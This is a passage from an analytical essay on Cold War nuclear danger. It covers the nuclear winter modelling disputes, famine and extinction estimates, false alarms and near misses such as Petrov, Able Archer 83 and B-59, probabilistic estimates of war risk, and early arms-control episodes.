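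The main dispute today is about a war in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs over cities. In 2007 Alan Robock's group at Rutgers University calculated in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* that such a war would cool the climate and reduce rainfall for years, because sunlight would heat the smoke and lift it high into the stratosphere. Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires themselves in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, compared with the 5 million the Rutgers group assumed. But the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removed it, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

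The Los Alamos team also ran its climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly at 9 to 13 kilometres, and found effects similar to those in the earlier studies. The two groups therefore largely agree on what high-altitude soot would do, but disagree about the fires. In a firestorm, many fires merge into one and drive a powerful column of hot air upward, as happened at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a forum post that compares the research, notes that a full firestorm forms in the Rutgers and Livermore models but not in the Los Alamos model.

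Wildfires provide some real-world evidence about how smoke rises. *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) describes a patch of smoke that rose to 35 kilometres in about three months as the sun heated it. This strongly supports the idea that smoke can lift itself once it is high enough. It doesn't show that smoke from burning cities would get that high, because thunderstorms created by the wildfires had carried this smoke up first. Cheung and colleagues' figures also imply that the wildfires put only about 22,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, less than a two-hundredth of the amount in the India–Pakistan case.

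Ross points out that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Both bodies of work are hard to check. According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, outsiders cannot easily get the data and code behind the Los Alamos study, and much of the opposing research comes from a few people who often rely on the same model runs.

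The Los Alamos result is weaker evidence about a war between the superpowers because it concerns 15-kiloton bombs, and a typical strategic warhead of the late Cold War had more than 25 times that yield. Fires that cover a larger area and release more heat can push smoke higher, so thousands of large bombs might cause a nuclear winter even though the small ones in the study did not.

### How cold, and for how long

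Robock's group also modelled a war between the United States and Russia that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) explains that this was the first nuclear winter study to use a full model of the atmosphere and ocean together, and the first to follow the climate for ten years. Including the ocean dealt with the old objection that TTAPS had ignored the warmth of the sea. According to Ross, the group found that the cooling could equal or exceed that of the coldest part of the last ice age. Joshua Coupe and colleagues repeated the case in 2019 with a newer model and again found severe cooling in both hemispheres, with the lowest temperatures two or three years after the war.

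Most studies of a full-scale war have assumed the same 150 million tonnes of soot. This makes their results easy to compare, but their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

The models also differ on how long soot stays in the stratosphere. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) found that the amount takes 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its starting level, whereas earlier models gave 4 to 6.5 years. If the soot declines by a constant percentage each year, 56 percent remains after five years under the 8.7-year estimate and 29 percent under the 4-year estimate.

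*Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (2026) is one of two recent studies that used models from outside the Rutgers group. Researchers at the University of Exeter simulated a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, and parts of Russia by about 5 °C. This supports the earlier findings on climate, but the simulation began with the soot already in the stratosphere, so it could not test the disputed step of how the soot gets there.

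Cheung and colleagues used a Canadian model to simulate an American–Russian war with 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot, much less than such simulations usually assume. More than two-thirds of the soot stayed below about 15 kilometres and was gone within a year. Six to fifteen years after the war, the world was still about 0.6 °C colder than normal with the most soot and 0.2 °C colder with the least. But in the first summer, the smallest amount slightly warmed the earth's surface.

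Robock, one of the referees of *Unexpected land-surface warming*, wrote that the model seemed neither to lift the soot into the stratosphere nor to rain it out, and that the paper had not explained the warming. A second referee noted that three of the four soot levels were based on only three runs each. The model also became unstable above about 40 million tonnes of soot, so it cannot be used to check the predictions for a full-scale war. The study is a reason to distrust precise forecasts for small amounts of soot, but it has little bearing on the worst Cold War cases.

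### The National Academies review

In 2021 Congress ordered an independent review of this research, which the National Academies published in June 2025. The committee proposed that future studies model four wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how any of these wars would affect the climate. Its instructions excluded radioactive fallout.

The National Academies committee concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about how countries would use their weapons, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Because errors add up from one step to the next, the committee did not think anyone could predict precise outcomes for a particular war. Robock, Xia and Mian take the report as confirmation that the only remaining question is how to model the catastrophe better. The committee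 did not go that far, and left open how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

The committee also criticised many earlier studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries have today. It thought a country would probably use about half of its stockpile.

This criticism is fair when old studies are used as a guide to the present, but it does not apply to the arsenals of the 1980s. In 1986 the two superpowers had about 69,000 warheads, half of which would be more than 34,000. Many were battlefield weapons or had been retired, but even half of the 25,000 strategic warheads that Turco and colleagues counted in 1990 would be six times the number used in the committee's largest war.

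The soot would not have been six times greater, however, because a city burns only once and war plans often aimed several weapons at the same place. Turco and colleagues calculated that 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the strategic arsenals, could burn up to half of the fuel in the main urban centres if aimed at cities. Once both sides had a few thousand warheads, the effect on the climate would have depended more on where they exploded than on how many there were. The size of the stockpiles mattered because it let planners hit nearly everything, which made widespread city fires hard to avoid even in a war against military targets.

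### From cold to famine

The most detailed estimate of famine comes from a 2022 study by Lili Xia, Robock and others, which combined climate simulations with models of crops, fisheries and livestock. In the case with 150 million tonnes of soot, average temperatures over the world's farmland fell by up to 14.8 °C, and the harvest of the main crops fell by about 90 percent in the third and fourth years. The table gives four of the study's cases, for a world population of 6.7 billion.

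| Soot | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In the largest case, famine kills almost 15 times as many people as the explosions do, and most of the deaths are in countries that no bomb hit. If famine had killed the same share of the world's population in 1986, which was about 4.9 billion, 3.9 billion people would have died.

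These totals depend heavily on how people respond. The study assumed that international trade in food would stop, that stocks would run out in the first year, and that farmers would still give half of their feed grain to animals. It also assumed that each country would give as many people as possible just enough food to live on and the others nothing. If people instead ate all the feed grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. So the 2.5 billion deaths in that case would come from failures of trade and sharing. With 150 million tonnes, the world's food supply would fall by about 80 percent, and no way of sharing it could prevent billions of deaths.

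The famine study left out things that would save lives, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and food made from seaweed or wood. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* works out balanced diets from such foods for the 150-million-tonne case, but it is unclear how much industry and trade would survive to produce them. The famine study also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, fallout, and ultraviolet damage to crops, all of which would worsen the famine.

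### Could everyone have died?

Sagan opened his 1983 article with warnings from several physicists who had worked on the bomb. One was Andrei Sakharov, who thought an all-out war would "with a certain degree of probability" destroy humanity as a species. Sagan cited estimates that the explosions alone could kill up to 1.1 billion people and seriously injure another 1.1 billion. Cold, darkness, radiation and the breakdown of medical care and food supplies would follow.

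Even if a war had killed 99 percent of the people alive in 1986, 49 million would have been left. Extinction would have required the war and its effects to reach every inhabited region and to outlast every group's food supply.

The strongest argument for human survival is that nearly all the likely targets were in the Northern Hemisphere, and the oceans keep southern lands from cooling as fast. Xia and colleagues found that Australia could feed its people even with 150 million tonnes of soot, because its wheat would hold up well, and that New Zealand would suffer less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could grow enough food without trade.

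Food stores would also last much longer for a small population. Stocks that would feed the whole population for four months contain enough calories to feed 1 percent of it for 33 years. Much of that food would rot or be out of reach, but survivors would need only a fraction of it to get through the coldest decade.

Humans have survived sudden cooling before. In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) report that newer evidence makes it unlikely that the eruption of the Toba supervolcano 74,000 years ago nearly wiped out the species, as scientists once thought. The people of that time had no stored grain or farms, but there were far fewer of them to feed, and they already knew how to live without a modern economy.

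Radiation would probably not have killed all the survivors. TTAPS estimated that in a 5,000-megaton war, people in the northern mid-latitudes who lived far from any target would receive up to 50 rads from sources outside the body and perhaps as much again from sources inside it. That total dose would cause many cancers, but killing half of those exposed would take about four times as much, received quickly.

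Ultraviolet light is a less familiar danger. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which 150 million tonnes of soot destroys about 75 percent of the world's ozone. The smoke blocks the extra ultraviolet at first, but as the sky clears six to ten years after the war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics passes 35. Anything above 11 counts as extreme. Xu and colleagues expect skin cancer to be a small part of the death toll, but nobody has worked out how this light would affect crops just as farming began to recover.

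The southern refuges are less certain than they look. In the Canadian simulations, soot spread almost evenly between the hemispheres within about two years. Australia's good result depends on how one model treats spring wheat, and the study did not examine whether Australian farmers could get fuel, fertiliser and spare parts. Refugees would also arrive from Asia.

The collapse of civilisation, meaning the loss of governments, industry and trade over most of the world, would be worse than mass famine but short of extinction. No climate model covers this. Survivors could be too few and too scattered to rebuild, and a later epidemic or another war might kill them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but that it would leave humanity much less able to cope with other threats.

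In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known numerical estimate, putting the chance that nuclear war would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000. This includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Ord argued that places such as New Zealand would probably survive a nuclear winter with most of their technology and institutions intact, but he allowed some chance that the science was wrong.

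Ord's figure combines the chance of a war with the chance that the war would lead to existential catastrophe. If, for illustration, the chance of a full-scale war in that century were 5 percent, his figure would imply a 2 percent chance that such a war would end in existential catastrophe. The figure is his personal judgement and did not come from a model. It refers to the arsenals of 2020. A war in 1986 would presumably have been more likely to have that outcome, because more cities would have burned.

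The best argument for assigning some probability to extinction is that scientists have missed large effects before. Governments built nuclear weapons for almost four decades before anyone noticed what the smoke might do to the climate, and estimates of the soot from a Cold War exchange go as high as 290 million tonnes, nearly twice the amount in the standard simulations. But everyone would die only if the cold were much worse or lasted much longer than the models predict, and every southern refuge also failed.

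A full-scale war in the 1980s would therefore probably have killed billions of people if the smoke had risen as high as most modellers expect, and hundreds of millions even if it had not. Extinction was much less likely, with perhaps a few chances in a hundred given such a war, but the evidence does not rule it out. The arsenals of 1986 were an extinction-level risk only if an outcome that unlikely counts as plausible.

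## False alarms, crises and estimates of the chance of war

The danger from the arsenals depended on the chance of war as well as its effects. Neither government wanted a full-scale war, but either could have started one by acting on a false alarm or misreading the other side in a crisis. The race made such mistakes more dangerous because each side could destroy many of the other's missiles within half an hour, which left leaders only minutes to decide whether to fire their own.

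### Why both sides prepared to fire quickly

A few missiles with MIRVs could destroy many silos, so a government that waited for enemy warheads to land might have little left to fire. It could avoid this through launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in flight, on evidence from satellites and radars alone. But a government that did this on a false alarm would start the war.

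In the early 1960s American radars could give about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Satellites later raised this to 25 to 30 minutes, though missiles from submarines near the coast would have arrived sooner. Checking the warning and launching a response would take up part of that time. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

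By 1979 the SIOP, the US nuclear war plan, included an option to fire Minuteman missiles on electronic warning of an attack, which the Pentagon called "launch under attack". William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, objected in a memorandum published by the National Security Archive that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos".

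At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre put Odom on a conference call about a possible submarine-launched missile. A West Coast radar indicated, with high confidence, that it would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described wondering how to use the remaining "four or five minutes". The duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing.

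Soviet leaders would have had even less time, because their country had no radars abroad to detect missiles early. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reports that Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s but chose retaliation instead and built a command system for it.

In peacetime, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order. If the General Staff judged an alarm valid, its duty officer would set up a conference call that probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not itself launch any missiles. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders decided whether to retaliate.

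The Soviet military accepted heavy losses under this procedure. According to a document that Podvig cites, it expected only about 15 percent of its mobile missile launchers to survive an attack, but thought that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considers such retaliation sufficient has little reason to fire early for fear of losing its missiles. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, though only after the first explosions.

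A CIA study published by the National Security Archive (2025) concluded, partly from secret Warsaw Pact writings, that Soviet doctrine did include launch on warning. Podvig agrees that the Soviet system made it technically possible. His account of the procedure is probably more reliable because it draws on people who worked on Soviet strategic forces. But they were describing how the system was meant to work, and no Soviet leader ever had to use it. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way.

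Short flight times also made it harder to decide who should have the power to order a nuclear strike. If only a few leaders can order retaliation, an enemy may hope to kill them before they act. Giving officers that power in advance, as the United States did with some commanders, makes retaliation more certain but also lets more people start a war. Soviet naval crews took custody of their nuclear torpedoes when they went to sea, and Soviet weapons of that period had no locks that required a code from higher command.

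### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The system used command rockets that could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos. If the leaders had issued a preliminary command before they died, officers at a reserve command post could launch these rockets. The officers would first have to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded and that they had lost contact with both the leadership and the General Staff's command centre.

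Witnesses disagree about whether the system could also act without them, as its nickname, "Dead Hand", suggests. Soviet designers considered sensors that would launch the command rockets on detecting the light, ground shock, radiation or air pressure of a nuclear attack. In the interviews summarised by Burr and Savranskaya, General Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored such a trigger but abandoned it as too dangerous and unreliable. Several other witnesses said the trigger was in place, for use only in a crisis.

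Podvig found Soviet documents that help explain the contradiction. In the 1980s officials discussed turning on an automatic mode during a period of threat and telling the United States that they had done so. Too few leaders supported the idea, and the system never operated in that mode. The documents are better evidence than the conflicting memories, so Perimeter was probably real but under human control. How much freedom its officers would have had is still unknown.

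Perimeter could have made a mistaken war less likely, because leaders who trust that someone will retaliate if they die have less reason to act on a doubtful alarm. But Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, was uneasy that it left launch orders to a few people and relied on so much automation. Perimeter also could not deter an attack on Soviet leaders unless Washington knew about it, and Moscow did not try to explain its command procedures to the Americans.

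### A broken bomber and a cornered submarine

Keeping weapons ready for use also exposed them to accidents. On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 on airborne alert leaked fuel and broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, carrying two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each. The break-up pulled the safety pins from one bomb. Its parachute opened and it went through most of its arming steps, as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. It did not explode because a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe".

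Nobody had time to intervene once the aircraft broke up. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, concluded in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it. An explosion would have killed many people but not necessarily started a war. Podvig thinks that most accidental explosions would probably not have led to escalation.

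Soviet bombers did not patrol with nuclear weapons, and none is known to have had a comparable accident. Soviet submarines did carry nuclear weapons on patrol, and they had frequent accidents. Three sank at sea with a total of 25 nuclear weapons aboard. In 1977 a missile exploded while sailors were loading it onto a submarine in Kamchatka, and its warhead landed undamaged in the water.

The submarine B-59 came closer to starting a war. On 27 October 1962, during the crisis over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, American ships and aircraft were trying to force it to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) reproduces the account of Vadim Orlov, who was on board. Orlov recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!", but then calmed down, consulted Vasily Arkhipov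 and the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

Orlov also described an order to prepare the torpedo, which the National Security Archive calls controversial. Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, gave his own account in Moscow in 1997. The History News Network quotes him as listing low passes by aircraft, more than 300 rounds of cannon fire and depth charges among the American actions. He said the greatest danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when an aircraft's searchlights blinded Savitsky and he could not understand what was happening. According to the National Security Archive, Arkhipov feared that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been firing at it or around it.

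Unlike officers responding to a missile warning, Savitsky had no fixed time limit, but by Arkhipov's account he could have decided to fire within seconds. The main failure was that neither side understood the other. The Americans thought they were pressing a conventional submarine to surface, while its crew had reason to think war might have begun. The restraint of a few officers prevented an attack, although Arkhipov played down his own part and how close Savitsky had come to firing.

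### The simulated attack of 1979

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Odom woke Brzezinski and told him that 250 missiles were on their way, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. According to the former CIA director Robert Gates, who heard the story from him, Brzezinski had not woken his wife because he thought everyone would soon be dead.

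Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running to test NORAD's computers, and it somehow reached the live warning display. Engineers could not reproduce the exact fault. Newspapers reported that a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

Sources also disagree about how long the doubt lasted. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says it lasted six minutes, by which time satellites had failed to confirm any missiles. Records published by the National Security Archive show that, eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war, though he was not on board.

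Officers dismissed the warning because they could check the display against the satellites and radars that were supposed to feed it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes that low tension between the two countries also made the officers sceptical.

Independent sensors protect well against false alarms because one can be checked against the other. Suppose that satellites and radars each give five false alarms a year, at random times, and that each alarm lasts ten minutes. A satellite alarm would overlap with a radar alarm only if they started within ten minutes of each other, which would happen about once in a thousand years. But this calculation doesn't hold if both systems share a cause of error, such as a computer that puts a false attack on everyone's screens, and the second sensor doesn't help if officers no longer have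 time to check it.

In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused two more alarms. It put the digit 2 into messages that should have shown zero missiles, so the Strategic Air Command received reports of 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that the sensors showed nothing unusual. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown warned Carter to expect more false alarms from other faults, but told him human safeguards left "no chance" of an irreversible step.

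### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The system gave Moscow at most 25 minutes' warning. The equipment appeared to be working, but the visual image did not confirm a launch. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm. He reasoned that a surprise American attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve far more missiles, and that the new system was unreliable. Investigators later found that the system's software had misread signals in difficult lighting.

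Podvig thinks the popular story that Petrov prevented a nuclear war exaggerates the danger. The alarm had probably gone automatically to the General Staff, which had received others, and officers there would probably have recognised it as false without him. If they had believed it, the most serious step the leaders could have taken was to issue the preliminary command. Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), adds that the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement at once, which officers expecting an American attack would have been unlikely to do.

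Other Soviet incidents support this view. In January 1978 a commander showing a visiting party official around a radar station ran a training programme without telling his superiors. The programme sent every higher command centre a report of a missile attack from China, and an army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed.

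These officers were right, but they distrusted the equipment partly because it had a bad record. As a warning system improves, its operators have more reason to believe it, so the few false alarms that remain could be more dangerous.

### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. Tension was high because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner in September, killing 269 people, and new American missiles were about to arrive in Europe. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed that one type, the Pershing II, could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

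The case for a near miss began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, who said Moscow had feared the exercise might hide preparations for a real attack. Since 1981 the KGB had been running RYaN, a programme to detect signs of a Western nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018) has published Soviet documents that confirm the programme and show that Andropov called warning of such a strike the KGB's main objective. Shortly after the exercise, the defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, complained that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from real preparations for war.

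The Soviet military also reacted. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief for the American air force in Europe, later wrote that the alert of a Soviet air army had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". In his memorandum, quoted in the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021), he asked what would have happened if American forces had raised their own alert in response, a step he had advised against. In 1990 a presidential advisory board praised his decision and concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger".

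Miles gives a very different account, based on East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet sources. He found that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Officials were arguing over which signs to watch for, and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. East German officers knew much of the exercise's script beforehand and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the world situation. Their spy at NATO headquarters reported no preparations for war.

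Moscow's behaviour also fits Miles's account. The Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use, when anyone who feared a disguised attack would have been most worried. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting after the airliner was shot down, but it did not hold one over the exercise, and its next session dealt with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said the exercise never came to the Politburo's attention.

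These sources have limits. The KGB's archives are largely closed, and allied officers may not have known what Soviet leaders feared. Retired officials had reasons to deny that they had panicked. Both sides of the debate cite the same witness, General Viktor Yesin of the missile forces. He told one interviewer that his forces had gone on combat alert, and another that commanders knew NATO was only conducting an exercise.

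Even so, the evidence favours Miles's view that Moscow was not about to strike. American reports of a Soviet alert cannot show what Soviet leaders believed, as War on the Rocks (2021) points out, and the National Security Archive itself accepts that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. Perroots's question is harder to dismiss. The exercise lasted days, so there was time to check the facts, but American intelligence misjudged how the Soviet side would react. If American forces had responded to the Soviet alert with their own, each side would have had real preparations to worry about.

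### Luck or caution

Scholars disagree about why none of these incidents led to war. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are "normal" in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect one another too quickly for anyone to step in. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that officials blamed cheap chips and careless individuals when the fault lay in the design of the whole system, and so learned too little. The 1979 alarm fits his argument because it came from a test meant to make the warning system more reliable.

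Benoît Pelopidas, another political scientist, puts more weight on luck. He argues that people looking back on a crisis tend to overestimate how well anyone controlled it, and that some disasters were avoided for reasons unrelated to good management. He also co-wrote Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), which describes the decades since 1945 as marked by "disturbing close calls".

Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge had been careful, and that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis.

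Caution and luck can both contribute to an outcome. Arkhipov may have been cautious, but it was partly luck that he, the brigade's chief of staff, was travelling on B-59 rather than another of its submarines. A useful test of luck's role is whether the outcome would have been the same with different people or slightly different timing. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 it probably would have been, since several people and sensors could have exposed the error. The outcome could easily have been different at Goldsboro, where it depended on a single switch, and on B-59, where it depended on the temper of a few exhausted men.

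Tertrais's count does not settle the matter either. Even if officers had handled 48 of 49 incidents safely, the one failure could have started a nuclear war. The false alarms also came at fortunate times. Scott Sagan points out that officers might have reacted more strongly if a warning had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

### Putting a number on the risk

Engineers often estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened by studying how often its early stages occur. Martin Hellman, an American engineer and cryptographer, applies this method to nuclear war. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2021), he illustrates it with the Concorde, which had its first fatal crash in July 2000. A tyre burst, debris pierced a fuel tank, the fuel caught fire and the aircraft crashed. Concorde's tyres had already failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners,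 and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank, so anyone who studied these first two steps could have seen the danger.

A nuclear war might start with a crisis like the one over Cuba. If such a crisis occurs every 50 years on average, the chance of one is 2 percent a year. Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. If those odds applied to each crisis, and half of the resulting wars became full-scale nuclear wars, the yearly risk from such crises alone would be between 0.33 and 0.5 percent. Other causes, such as false alarms or a war over Berlin, would add to it. Hellman estimates that the total risk is on the order of 1 percent a year.

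The method is weak because nobody has observed the last steps. Hellman suggests that B-59 had roughly a 25 percent chance of using its torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. That is a guess based on two people's reported behaviour in a disputed incident. Hellman argues that even a figure accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred can be useful. A risk of one in 100 million a year would be acceptable, but a risk of 1 percent a year would mean that a child born today was more likely than not to see a nuclear war.

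Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler published a narrower model in 2013, covering only wars that begin when American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram that shows which events must occur together to cause a disaster. For illustration, if there were one serious false alarm a year, the two countries were in crisis 2 percent of the time, and leaders in a crisis would act on one such alarm in ten, the risk would be 1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.2 percent a year. The model's estimates ranged from well under a tenth of a percent to about 7 percent a year, depending largely on whether leaders might also act on a false alarm in calm times.

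The Forecasting Research Institute instead asked nuclear experts, and forecasters with strong records on other questions, for their judgement. In its 2024 survey, the median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, and the median forecaster gave 1 percent. Spread evenly over the period, these figures come to about 0.24 and 0.05 percent a year, well below Hellman's estimate. However, they are for this century, and the risk during the Cold War may have been higher.

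Small yearly risks add up. If the chance of war is 1 percent every year, the chance of avoiding it is 0.99 for one year and 0.99⁴⁵, or about 0.64, for 45 years. That leaves about a 36 percent chance of at least one war. The table gives the results for other rates.

| Chance of war each year | Chance of 45 years without war | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96% | 4% |
| 1% | 64% | 36% |
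| 2% | 40% | 60% |
| 5% | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 99.1% |

The table also shows that the Cold War's peaceful end is only limited evidence about the yearly risk of war. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, the chance of 45 peaceful years would have been less than one in a hundred, so a rate that high is very unlikely. The usual statistical standard, which rejects a rate if it gives the observed result less than a 5 percent chance, rules out anything above about 6.4 percent. But at a yearly risk of 1 percent, the chance of 45 peaceful years is almost two-thirds. Peace is only one and a half times as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, so the outcome barely helps to choose between those two rates.

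The risk also varied from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk between 1955 and 2021. We can therefore learn little about the next crisis from a long quiet period, and there have been too few crises to measure how often they end in war. Bennett, in *Historical Case Study*, makes the same point about nuclear close calls in general, comparing their small number to the number of space shuttle flights. An average risk of 1 percent a year during the Cold War is plausible, but so are rates several times higher or lower.

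## Treaties and unilateral restraint as tests of whether the race could be slowed

Hines thought the Soviet Union would have kept building even if the United States had cut back, though he had no document to prove it. Several times between 1946 and 1991, one government held back or both agreed to a limit, and the responses partly test his view.

| Episode | Offer or agreement | Did the rival match it? | Means of checking | What grew meanwhile |
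|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | International control of atomic energy, then an end to the American bomb | No | Inspectors, if Moscow had agreed | Both bomb programmes |
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | No nuclear tests | Yes, for almost three years | Sensors outside the other country | The American stockpile |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | American renunciation, then a treaty | Only on paper | None | A secret Soviet programme |
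| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | A freeze on missile launchers and tight limits on defences | Yes | Satellites | Warheads per missile |
| Soviet test moratorium, 1985–87 | No Soviet tests | No | Seismometers | American tests went on |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No land-based missiles of intermediate range | Yes, for more than 20 years | Inspectors at bases and factories | Little |
| START, 1991 | Fewer strategic weapons | Yes | Inspectors and shared data | Little |
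| Cuts of autumn 1991 | Withdrawal of most short-range weapons | Mostly | None | Little |

### Who goes first

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onward. Its inspectors would have free access, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko, representing the Soviet Union, wanted governments to ban the bomb first and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss controls afterwards.

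The sequence Baruch proposed would have stopped the Soviet project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have given up their bombs with no way of knowing whether Moscow was building its own. Baruch's plan failed in the United Nations after the Soviet Union refused to vote for it.

These negotiations were a poor test of restraint because the United States did not limit its own weapons program while they were under way. It had about nine bombs that summer and exploded two of them at Bikini Atoll in July. Stalin had made a Soviet bomb a national priority ten months earlier, and a better offer might not have changed his mind.

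The test moratorium of 1958 was simpler, since each side only had to stop doing something the other could largely detect. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain finished their own tests and stopped at the end of October. The Soviets tested twice more in early November, and then none of the three exploded a nuclear weapon for almost three years.

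During the pause, the negotiators could not agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though it did not do so immediately. On 30 August 1961 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would resume testing, and its first test took place two days later. The series was so large, and one of its bombs so huge, that Soviet engineers must have spent months preparing it. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet Union did.

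Each government matched the other's restraint for as long as it saw an advantage in it. The pause in testing did little to slow the race, because factories could keep making weapons from already-tested designs. The American stockpile grew from about 7,300 warheads in 1958 to about 22,200 in 1961.

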